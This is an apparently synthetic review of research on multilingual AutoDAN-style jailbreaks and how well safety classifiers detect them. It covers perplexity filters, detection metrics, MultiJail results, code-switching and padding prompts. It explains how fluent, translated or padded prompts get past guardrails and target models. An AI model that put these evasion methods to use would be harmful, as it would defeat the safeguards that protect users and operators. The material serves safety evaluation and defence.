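# Multilingual AutoDAN-style jailbreak prompts and their effect on safety classifiers

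## Safety classifiers, jailbreaks and how detection is scored

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels text entering or leaving a chatbot as safe or unsafe, so that the operator can block the unsafe part. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Guardrails exist partly to stop jailbreaks, but developers train them mostly on English text, as Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a review of 43 papers. In 2023 Liu and colleagues released AutoDAN, a program that automatically searches for jailbreak prompts that look like ordinary prose. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) then ran the search in languages other than English for *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*, and four open guardrails scored lower on the resulting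 prompts than on earlier multilingual jailbreaks. The meaning of that drop depends a good deal on which part of a prompt the guardrails responded to and how the score counts mistakes.

### Two layers of protection

A guarded chatbot has two defences. One is the refusal that developers train into the language model itself, by fine-tuning it on examples of requests to decline. Because a jailbreak aims at this model, researchers call it the target model. The other defence is the guardrail, a separate program that an operator can add or replace without touching the target model's weights. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as a nested function:

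Filter( LLM( Filter(P) ) )

The inner filter checks the prompt, the target model writes a reply, and the outer filter checks the reply. In this setup, a jailbreak counts as successful only if neither filter blocks it and the reply is harmful.

A prompt can easily get past the target model but not the guardrail, or the reverse, because the two models do different jobs. The target model writes a reply, and its training pushes it both to help and to refuse; a jailbreak shifts that balance. The guardrail only produces a label. Wording that makes the target model comply may not change the label, or may make the prompt easier to flag. Xin and colleagues report that an attack called Adaptive worked on the open model Mistral-7B 99% of the time, yet Meta's classifier Llama Guard flagged every one of the prompts.

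The opposite case turns up in Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails. They took 315 Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a manually translated set of harmful questions, and put Llama Guard in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard let 95.2% of the prompts through. Only 4.4% of them drew a harmful answer, which is exactly the rate with no guardrail at all. So the guardrail added nothing here and the target model did all the work. (Some caution about that 4.4%: the judge counted only replies with the top harm score of 5, so a vague or garbled Bengali answer would count as a failed attack just as a refusal would.)

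### How a guardrail produces a label

Wang and colleagues divide guardrails into fixed rules (such as keyword patterns), small statistical classifiers and full language models. They also group guardrails by whether they act before the target model runs, during generation or after it has replied. Those that act during generation inspect the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. Outsiders lack that access for closed commercial models.

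The four guardrails in Yang and colleagues' test are all language models fine-tuned to classify: Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Defensive (a further-trained Llama Guard) and MD-Judge, which starts from Mistral 7B. The general recipe goes back to Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*. Their classifier takes in one block of text with four parts:

- a safety policy, meaning numbered categories of violation with a description of what each allows and forbids
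- a statement of whether to assess the user's message or the model's reply
- the conversation
- the format of the answer

The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the next line lists the violated categories. The model assigns a probability to every candidate token before picking one, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

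Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B this way on about three quarters of 13,997 annotated examples. All the fine-tuning data was in English, and they gave no assurance that the classifier would work in other languages.

The threshold is a policy choice that affects every later result. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Operators who want to catch more can use 0.35 instead, and prompts on which the classifier is too uncertain go to review. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two rules for choosing the threshold. One finds the best overall balance between catches and false alarms. The other sets it at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that all of them are caught. That guarantee covers only the examples already collected, and a new style of jailbreak may well score below the threshold.

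### Checking the prompt or checking the reply

Checking the prompt and checking the reply can give different results for the same exchange. In Llama Guard's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe. A harmful prompt can also get a safe reply, such as a refusal.

A prompt classifier can act before the target model writes anything, but it has to infer harm from the request, which an attacker can disguise. A response classifier assesses what the target model actually produced, though usually only once the reply is complete. Some newer guardrails avoid this wait by scoring the reply as it streams. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers from the Chinese developer Qwen. The generative version assesses a whole prompt or reply, while the streaming version updates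 its label at each token.

However, response classifiers sometimes score the prompt rather than the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested this with pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply. A conventionally trained guardrail classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, because it had mostly learned to score the prompt. In the first batch of the paper's training data, nearly 98% of unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. This is a company's report on its own product, but the test is simple and the reported failure is unflattering.

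Yang and colleagues measured prompt classification, so their scores don't show whether a check on the reply would have caught the same attacks.

### The underlying question and the jailbreak instruction

Most jailbreak prompts have two components. The underlying question is the harmful request, such as how to build a weapon. The jailbreak instruction is the text around it that pushes the target model to comply, such as a demand that it play a character who never refuses. Each component can be in English or another language, and either one may cause a guardrail to flag the prompt.

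Meta trained Prompt Guard, a small classifier, to recognise jailbreaks and injected commands, whereas Llama Guard's categories concern harmful subject matter. In Wang and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard stopped all 1,000 handwritten jailbreak prompts collected from the web but none of the 315 Bengali questions, which have no jailbreak instruction around them. Bengali is probably not the whole explanation, because Prompt Guard also let through 94% of the English prompts from TAP, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. These results suggest that the classifier had learned what familiar jailbreak instructions look like and that its output depended little or not at all on the question.

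A high detection rate on jailbreak prompts with foreign-language questions is weak evidence that a guardrail understands the language. If the instruction is a well-known English text, the guardrail may detect the prompt from that text alone. Translating or rewording the instruction removes that cue, so the score depends much more on whether the guardrail understands the rest of the prompt.

### Counting hits and false alarms

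Xin and colleagues tested six guardrails on 417 harmful prompts and 417 benign ones on matching topics, with no jailbreak instruction added. The rates they report for Llama Guard work out to roughly these counts:

| | Classifier output: unsafe | Classifier output: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 400 | 17 | 417 |
| Benign prompts | 25 | 392 | 417 |

Four measures follow from the table.

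- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 400 / 417 = 0.96.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags: 25 / 417 = 0.06.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 400 / 425 = 0.94.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.95.

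Precision depends on the share of prompts that are harmful as well as on the classifier. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the same Llama Guard would flag about 96 harmful prompts and 594 benign ones in every 10,000, and its precision would fall to about 14%.

F1 can reward a classifier for flagging everything, a weakness that matters particularly for multilingual tests. In Xin and colleagues' set-up, Prompt Guard flagged all 834 prompts, which made it useless as a filter, but it still earned an F1 of 0.67. (Wang and colleagues found far fewer false alarms from the same classifier, possibly because the two teams counted its three output labels, benign, injection and jailbreak, differently.) The problem is worse on a test set with no benign prompts, where precision is 1 as long as the classifier flags anything. F1 then reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall), and flagging everything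 earns a perfect score. An F1 of 0.50 on such a set means that the classifier caught only a third of the prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested Aegis-Defensive on XSafety, a multilingual set that contains only unsafe prompts. Its F1 score, on a scale of 100, was 73.1 outside English and 67.6 in English. They suggest that over-flagging may explain the higher score outside English, because on another dataset, which included safe prompts, the classifier wrongly flagged a large share of the safe prompts in low-resource languages. *BabelSafe* (2026), a newer multilingual benchmark, reports recall, false positive rate and F1 for ordinary prompts, but only accuracy for prompts with an attack added. Those prompts are all unsafe, so accuracy on them is the same as recall.

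Scores also depend on the labelling convention. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts in many languages, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports an F1 for the 4-billion-parameter version that is 13 to 44 points higher in strict mode, depending on the language, even though the classifier and prompts are the same. Inan and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. On this measure, Llama Guard reached 0.945 on its developers' own test prompts but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, so a good score on a developer's own test set may not carry over to other data.

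### Detection is not attack success

Unlike these classifier metrics, the attack success rate describes the target model. It is the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces a harmful reply, usually as judged by another language model. Xin and colleagues measured both classifier performance and attack success rate for English AutoDAN prompts, with Llama Guard checking prompts and replies.

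| | Llama-2-7B as target | Mistral-7B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no guardrail | 17% | 98% |
| Prompts that Llama Guard flagged | 65% | 67% |
| Cases that Llama Guard missed at both checks | 35% | 13% |

AutoDAN was nearly six times as successful against Mistral as against Llama-2, while the share of flagged prompts hardly differed. The bottom row shows that more cases got past the guardrail on Llama-2, even though it was harder to attack. This is probably because Llama-2 mostly refused, and a refusal contains nothing for the reply check to flag. Many of the missed cases therefore did no harm. A fall in a guardrail's detection rate means that one layer has weakened, but finding out how many more attacks get past every layer takes a separate measurement.

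### Resource levels

Researchers grade languages by how much text exists for training models. The best-known scheme, from Joshi and colleagues' *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), has six classes based on the amounts of raw text and annotated data. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reproduces their counts with examples. For each class, Krasnodębska and colleagues calculated the share of safety datasets in their review that include at least one language from that class.

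| Class | Number of languages | Examples | Safety datasets covering the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most resources) | 7 | English, Japanese | 89.7% |
| 4 | 18 | Russian, Hindi | 69.2% |
| 3 | 28 | Afrikaans, Urdu | 48.7% |
| 2 | 19 | Zulu, Irish | 28.2% |
| 1 | 222 | Nepali, Telugu | 20.5% |
| 0 (fewest resources) | 2,191 | Sinhala | 7.7% |

Joshi and colleagues measured raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is a better guide, and multilingual safety research has largely used that measure. Yang and colleagues follow MultiJail in using Common Crawl to sort languages into high-resource (Chinese, German and Russian), medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Indonesian) and low-resource (Bengali and Swahili) groups. The two schemes do not match exactly,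 as Russian is in Yang and colleagues' top group but Joshi and colleagues' second-highest class. In Yang and colleagues' averages, "low-resource" means Bengali and Swahili, which each have tens of millions of speakers and far more text online than almost any language in class 0.

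## What AutoDAN-style search optimises and why its output looks like ordinary text

AutoDAN searches for jailbreak instructions that make a target model begin its reply as though it were going to help. The search doesn't use a guardrail's output, so any prompt that gets past a guardrail does so as a side effect of attacking a different model. The prompts are readable because Liu and colleagues wanted them to pass a simple filter that could stop automated jailbreaks in 2023 by blocking strange-looking text.

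### How the search scores a prompt

Before AutoDAN, people wrote jailbreak prompts by hand or generated them with programs such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). Handwritten prompts read normally but took effort to write, and they could stop working when a developer updated the model. GCG was automatic, but it added a string of near-gibberish to the request. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed AutoDAN to generate readable prompts automatically.

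An AutoDAN-style search tries many wordings of the jailbreak instruction. It combines each one with the underlying question and calculates how likely the target model's reply is to open with a phrase of agreement. The search keeps the wordings that raise this probability and continues from them. It uses the opening as a stand-in for the full answer because nobody can write the right reply to every harmful question in advance. Compliant replies tend to start in much the same way whatever the question, so the probability of such an opening can serve as a single score to improve.

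A reply can start agreeably and then drift off topic, so Liu and colleagues measured both how often the model avoided refusing and how often a second language model judged that it had really answered the request. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the stronger of their two AutoDAN versions scored 98% on the first measure and 92% on the second across 520 harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 61% and 66%.

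The score contains no reward for good prose. AutoDAN's prompts are readable because the search considers only readable candidates in the first place.

Liu and colleagues state two limits of their method. The first is computing time, since each prompt took about 12 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, though GCG needed 15. The second is that the search did poorly against Llama 2 when the model had a robust system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The main Llama 2 results above come from tests without one. Both limits concern models from 2023 and are little guide to how the method would do against current ones.

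### The perplexity filter

The filter that AutoDAN was meant to get past relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the usual formula for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The scoring model processes the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. If the average is 2, the perplexity is e², or about 7, which is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens at each position. If the average is 6, the perplexity is about 403. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

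Ordinary sentences have low perplexity because each word narrows down what can follow. In a GCG string, almost every token is hard to predict from the ones before it. When Alon and Kamfonas scored 1,407 GCG prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold for its perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, a standard English test set. The filter therefore let all of those requests through. It was meant to catch strange text and left harmful meaning to other defences. It stopped every GCG prompt on four of five chat models and 99% of them on the fifth.

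They also tried a windowed version, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk is above the threshold. This helps when a short piece of gibberish follows a long, fluent request. Suppose 80 tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2 and the other 20 have an average of 7. The average for the whole prompt is 3, so its perplexity is only about 20, but a window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of about 1,100. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models.

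Averaged over the five models, the basic filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high to refuse every flagged prompt outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead. Alon and Kamfonas found harmless prompts whose perplexity was ten times that of the attacks. Because many of these were very short and GCG prompts are long, they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in their test set and flagged no harmless prompts there, but it missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

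### Why fluent jailbreaks get through

Handwritten jailbreaks get through because they are ordinary prose, and AutoDAN's output resembles them far more than it resembles GCG's. Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of all three with GPT-2. The ranges below cover prompts made for three target models, and the last column is the logarithm of the perplexity.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-2 perplexity | Average negative log-probability per token |
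|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 23 | 3.1 |
| AutoDAN | 37–54 | 3.6–4.0 |
| GCG | 459–1,532 | 6.1–7.3 |

The search makes prompts somewhat less fluent, so AutoDAN's have higher perplexity than the handwritten ones, but it is still far below a filter threshold near 1,000. With a threshold based on AdvBench, as in Jain and colleagues' test, the filter sharply reduced GCG's success and left AutoDAN's unchanged.

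*AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same name to a different method, which uses gradients, and reports a result that is even worse for the filter. The text that this method adds to a request had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126. A filter would have had to block over 90% of normal prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%. (The 12 is not comparable with the figures in the table, because Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B as the scoring model and scored only the added text.) The shared name causes some confusion in later work, but Yang and colleagues' multilingual test uses Liu and colleagues' search.

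Later tests mostly confirm the pattern. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related attack, in which someone hides commands in an email that the model will read. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources against six open models and tried five thresholds. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Each prompt appears 30 times in those records, so the evidence is more limited than the total suggests. They see the result as a mismatch between the filter and the attack, since the filter does work against the gibberish it was built to catch.

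Liu and colleagues' measurements don't support Pratap and colleagues' decision to group AutoDAN with GCG among attacks that leave statistically unusual strings. The perplexity figure that Pratap and colleagues cite for the group comes from GCG alone.

In the one contrary result, *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that a sliding-window filter, with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, cut AutoDAN's success to near zero. Showing that older attacks fail helps the paper promote its own, but the result is plausible because a filter that looks for the oddest stretch of ten tokens can catch a single clumsy phrase in a prompt that reads well on average. The claim that perplexity filters miss AutoDAN is therefore well supported for filters that average over the whole prompt, but less certain for strict windowed ones. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and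 Contextual Information* narrows the search further by looking for suspicious text token by token.

Most work on input filters has moved away from perplexity. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from perplexity checks to models that assess whether the meaning is harmful, and then to models that reason about the user's intent before giving a label. The four guardrails in Yang and colleagues' test belong to the middle stage. They do not apply a perplexity threshold, so fluency alone cannot explain why they miss a prompt, although it does remove an easy cue and leave them to rely on the meaning.

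### Ordinary text in other languages

A perplexity filter has a further weakness outside English, because a model also predicts text poorly when its training data included little of that language. In Alon and Kamfonas's harmless prompts, short messages had higher perplexity when they contained non-English tokens, program code, mathematics or misspelled English.

A text's perplexity depends heavily on how well the scoring model knows the language. *Trans-Tokenization and Cross-lingual Vocabulary Transfers* (2024) reports that ordinary Tatar text had a perplexity of about 60 under Mistral, a general-purpose model, and about 11 under a version adapted to Tatar, a Turkic language with relatively little text online. The higher score reflects Mistral's weaker knowledge of Tatar, not anything suspicious in the text.

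The size of the penalty is hard to predict, though, because models tokenise text differently. Mistral splits Tatar words into about 2.6 times as many pieces as the adapted model does, and the figure of 60 includes a correction for this. A simple filter would use Mistral's uncorrected perplexity per token, which is about 23. This figure may be lower because the later pieces of a word are easy to guess once a model has seen the first. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let this Tatar text through, but one strict enough to catch fluent jailbreaks might block it.

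An operator also can't copy a threshold from one model to another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models are not comparable. Giving each language its own model doesn't remove the problem. *CCNet* (2019), which used perplexity to sort web pages by quality, did this and still found that the spread of scores differed between languages. It attributed the difference to the amount of training text (the English model had about 45 times as much as the Gujarati one) and chose a separate threshold for each language.

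None of these works measured how often a jailbreak filter blocks harmless prompts in one language compared with another. A single threshold tuned on English would probably block more harmless prompts from speakers of poorly covered languages, though how many more is unknown and surely depends on the scoring model. Such a filter could also appear to do well on multilingual jailbreaks simply because it flags the language.

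### The guardrail is outside the search

AutoDAN's score depends only on the target model and not on a guardrail's label, so the search does not favour wordings that the guardrail would label safe. It may just as easily settle on one that the guardrail readily detects. In Xin and colleagues' English test, Llama Guard still flagged about two thirds of AutoDAN prompts.

A test of a guardrail on these prompts therefore measures transfer, meaning how well an attack on one model works on another. Transfer can vary widely even between chat models. Liu and colleagues took prompts that AutoDAN had produced against Vicuna and tried them on two other chat models, where they avoided a refusal 71% of the time on Guanaco-7B and 6% of the time on Llama-2-7B. A guardrail differs even more from the target model, since it produces a label instead of a reply, and its detection rate may change if the search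 runs against a different target model.

The worst case for a guardrail is an attacker who optimises against it directly. Jain and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know every part of the defence, from gray-box attackers, who lack access to key parts such as the detection model. They consider resisting gray-box attackers the more realistic goal for defenders, because companies keep their models secret. AutoDAN uses the guardrail even less than a gray-box attacker could, since its search does not use the guardrail's answers.

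Jain and colleagues' experiment with the perplexity filter shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. Ordinary GCG prompts almost never passed the filter. When the researchers made low perplexity part of GCG's goal, nearly all of the prompts could pass the basic filter and about 20% could pass the windowed one, but the prompts then worked only about as well as the harmful request with no jailbreak. GCG could not satisfy both goals at once, and Jain and colleagues left open whether a better search could. AutoDAN, which appeared later the same year, partly answered that question by producing prompts that were both fluent and effective.

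The AutoDAN results don't settle whether a search could find prompts that both jailbreak a target model and evade a modern guardrail. Because AutoDAN prompts aren't optimised to evade the guardrail, a high detection rate on them probably overestimates how well it would detect prompts that are. A low detection rate is harder to excuse for the same reason.

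## Where a second language can enter a jailbreak prompt

Some multilingual jailbreak studies translate only the underlying question. Others also put the jailbreak instruction in another language, or mix languages within a sentence. The input to a guardrail differs in each case.

| Case | Underlying question | Jailbreak instruction | What the guardrail has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Not English | None | The meaning of the question |
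| English instruction | Not English | English | The question, plus an English text that it may recognise |
| Both parts non-English | Not English | Not English | Both parts, but only through the other language |
| Code-switched | Two or more languages mixed | Usually none | The question, partly through any English words left in it |

### MultiJail and its two scenarios

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a dataset whose questions were reused in several later guardrail tests. It began with 315 harmful questions in English. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the other 300 were the opening lines of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated the questions into nine languages, making 3,150 prompts including the English originals.

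Deng and colleagues chose three languages from each resource level. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of the text in Common Crawl; Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1%.

In the unintentional scenario (the question-only case), the model receives only the question, as when someone asks in their own language and gets past the safety training without trying to. In the intentional scenario (the English-instruction case), the question comes with a popular handwritten role-play instruction in English, as if an attacker had copied the instruction from a website and run the question through a translator.

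The tests used the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4, with no separate guardrail. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

| Scenario | Language of the question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Unintentional | Average of nine others | 10.19% | 5.96% |
| Intentional | English | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Intentional | Average of nine others | 80.92% | 40.71% |

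Language made a large difference when the prompt contained only the question. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to two of the 315 English questions, and its unsafe rate rose from 4.34% in the high-resource languages to 14.92% in the low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues summarise this as a threefold risk for speakers of low-resource languages. Much of the increase comes from Bengali, where the rate was 28.25%. The average for Swahili and Javanese is about 8%, closer to twice the high-resource rate.

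Translation quality seems to have mattered little. ChatGPT's average rose slightly, to 11.15%, when machine translations replaced the human ones.

Adding the English instruction had a far bigger effect than changing the language of the question. The instruction raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English by about 71 points, and asking the question in another language added only 9 more. The gap between higher- and lower-resource languages also mostly disappeared. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the instruction dominating the model's decision, which makes the language of the question matter less.

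They then translated the instruction as well, so that both parts were non-English. The average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest falls in low-resource languages. They suspect that the model did not fully understand the translated instruction and so failed to follow it. Part of the fall could also come from the scoring, since the judge labelled irrelevant or incoherent replies "invalid" rather than unsafe.

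### How far the 2023 results still hold

The question-only figures are now mostly out of date for large commercial models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six newer models on 200 plain harmful questions in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to between 3% and 8% of the questions, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to between 1.5% and 6%. Sonnet 4's rate in English was as high as in any other language.

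Smaller open models still had the old gap. Llama 3.1 8B went from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, also report that single translated prompts were ineffective against commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Multi-turn conversations worked much better, but they also worked in English, where the harmful response rate ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Both are small models that their developers have since replaced.

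Atil and colleagues also tested two jailbreaks, and these could reverse which languages were safer. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave unsafe replies to 11.5% of plain questions in English and 47.5% in Telugu. With a jailbreak instruction that its creators had optimised against GPT-4o, the rates rose to 99% and 58%. Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer for plain questions but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, though their results for the larger models support this less well. With the same instruction, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 15% of English prompts and 82% of Bengali ones, while Sonnet 4 refused every English prompt but gave unsafe replies to 47.5% of Swahili ones.

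### The two multilingual versions of AutoDAN

In the 2024 guardrail study, Yang and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' search in other languages against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined the resulting instructions with MultiJail questions in the same languages, so both parts of each prompt were non-English. They report how well four guardrails detected the prompts but not how often the prompts worked on the target model.

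*Automated Generation of Multilingual Jailbreak Prompts*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, adapts AutoDAN and GCG to produce prompts in several languages and reports high success rates against open models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Its abstract suggests, as a reason for the work, that automated multilingual prompts could make it easier to evade content moderation, but it gives no result to support this and mentions no test of a classifier. The success rates therefore cannot confirm or contradict the drop in detection that Yang and colleagues found. The abstract also does not specify which part of a prompt is in which language, so these prompts are harder to place in the scheme.

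### Mixed-language prompts

Multilingual people ordinarily code-switch, so a guardrail has to handle mixed-language prompts even when nobody is attacking. Code-switching became prominent as an attack with a 2024 test set by Yoo and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to merge versions of the same MultiJail question in different languages into one prompt. According to *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of language models for code-switched text, their main result was that target models comply more often as the number of languages in the prompt grows, particularly when some are low-resource.

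In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails on a milder version that mixed English with only one other language at a time, which they considered closer to how people really write. They compared their own guardrail, also called MrGuard and trained on data in several languages, with five others. Most of the team had also worked on the 2024 guardrail study.

They also ran a test outside the four cases. They kept the harmful question in one language but placed it among harmless questions in Vietnamese, so the second language served only as padding.

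The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) on MultiJail before and after each change. The third column of scores is an average over English and several other languages.

| Guardrail | English questions | English mixed with one other language | Unmixed questions, several languages | The same, among harmless Vietnamese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.22 | 96.68 | 96.50 | 92.37 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.35 | 92.95 | 85.09 | 78.78 |
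| WildGuard | 95.17 | 81.83 | 62.79 | 45.57 |
| DuoGuard | 90.62 | 71.22 | 51.90 | 0.58 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.69 | 45.59 | 36.03 | 2.42 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.68 | 77.12 | 77.08 | 8.65 |

On MultiJail, every guardrail's F1 score was lower on mixed prompts than on English ones, by between 1.5 points for MrGuard and 41 for Aegis 2.0. MultiJail contains only unsafe prompts, so F1 can be converted to recall, and Aegis 2.0 went from catching roughly 77% of the prompts to about 30%. On XSafety, Aegis 2.0 again lost the most (27 points) and MrGuard the least (about 1).

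The *MrGuard* paper credits the better results to reasoning, because MrGuard and GuardReasoner both write a short analysis before giving a label. GuardReasoner and Aegis 2.0 both started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on English data alone, yet GuardReasoner lost only 2.4 points, so the base model can't explain the difference. Reasoning may, but GuardReasoner also had about four times as many training examples as Aegis 2.0.

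Code-switching does not seem to be a special weakness of guardrails, although the comparison with English makes it look like one. All six guardrails scored at least as high on the mixed prompts as on the unmixed questions in several languages, even though the unmixed average includes English. WildGuard scored 19 points higher. On XSafety, four of the six scored at least as high on the mixed prompts, and in the 2024 study three of four guardrails did better on heavily mixed MultiJail questions than on fully translated ones. The most likely reason is that a half-English question still contains English words that the guardrail can assess.

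The padding test produced much larger losses for some guardrails. Code-switching barely affected Llama Guard 3, but its detection rate fell from roughly 63% of the harmful questions to under 5% when harmless Vietnamese questions surrounded them. It is unclear whether the Vietnamese caused the drop, because there was no matching test with harmless questions in English. A guardrail that mostly responds to the overall tone of a prompt could miss one harmful line among several harmless ones in any language. The paper also describes the padding language as low-resource, while MultiJail puts Vietnamese in its high-resource group.

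All of these prompts are unsafe, so neither test measures how often the guardrails would block harmless code-switched messages. MrGuard's near-perfect scores would be less impressive if it also flagged many harmless ones.

### Why results from one case do not carry over

A familiar English instruction made MD-Judge appear much better at other languages than it was. In the 2024 study, MD-Judge missed most of the non-English MultiJail questions when they appeared alone, but flagged almost all of them when the English role-play instruction came first.

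The English instruction doesn't always help the guardrail, though. Both Llama Guard models scored lower on the non-English questions with it than without it, perhaps because the fictional framing made the request look less serious. Because the same instruction moved different guardrails' scores in opposite directions, you can't estimate how a guardrail will do against a full jailbreak prompt by adjusting its question-only score by a fixed amount.

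Results for target models cannot substitute for tests of safety classifiers. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction, ChatGPT produced fewer unsafe replies. But the same change would make the prompt harder to detect for a guardrail that relies on recognising the English instruction.

Deng and colleagues translated wording that had worked in English, whereas an AutoDAN-style search tests its wordings in the target language. The 22-point fall for translated instructions may therefore not apply to prompts found by search. These prompts also differ from the handwritten instruction in more than language, which makes guardrail scores for the two harder to compare.

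Different ways of changing a question's language seem to have different effects. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared four of them in 18 languages: ordinary translation, code-switching, transliteration (writing a language in another script) and translationese (the stilted style of translated text). Each produced a distinct pattern of vulnerability in the target models. The abstract covers refusals by chat models, not detection by guardrails, but the finding is another reason not to average the different kinds of test into a single multilingual score.

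The code-switching results are a poor guide to AutoDAN prompts. The mixed-language questions in the MrGuard test had no jailbreak instruction and were still partly in English, whereas a multilingual AutoDAN prompt has a long instruction and little or no English for the guardrail to use.

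## The 2024 test of four classifiers on multilingual AutoDAN prompts

The direct evidence on how guardrails handle non-English AutoDAN prompts comes from one test in the 2024 study by Yang, Dan, Roth and Lee. Aegis-Defensive caught about 57% of the prompts, Llama Guard 3 about 51%, Llama Guard 2 about 25% and MD-Judge about 7%. These percentages are conversions from the published F1 scores and depend on an assumption about averaging. All four guardrails did worse on these prompts than on translated questions with no jailbreak instruction. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the language and how much from the automated search, because the team changed both at once.

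### What the team tested

The jailbreak test was a small part of a benchmark of seven datasets. The team also used the benchmark to compare languages by resource level and to see whether changing the safety policy in a guardrail's input affected its labels.

| Dataset | English prompts | Other languages | Source of the non-English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 1,000 | 8 | Translated by the team |
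| Aegis | 1,199 | 8 | Translated by the team |
| Moderation | 1,680 | 8 | Translated by the team |
| RTP-LX | 999 | 15 | Already multilingual |
| PTP | 5,000 | 7 | Already multilingual |
| MultiJail | 315 | 9 | Already multilingual |
| XSafety | 2,800 | 9 | Already multilingual |

For the jailbreak test, the team gave the guardrails MultiJail questions in English, in another language or in a mixture of many languages. In a further version, the non-English question followed the English role-play instruction that Deng and colleagues had used for their intentional scenario. In the AutoDAN version, the question and the instruction were in the same non-English language.

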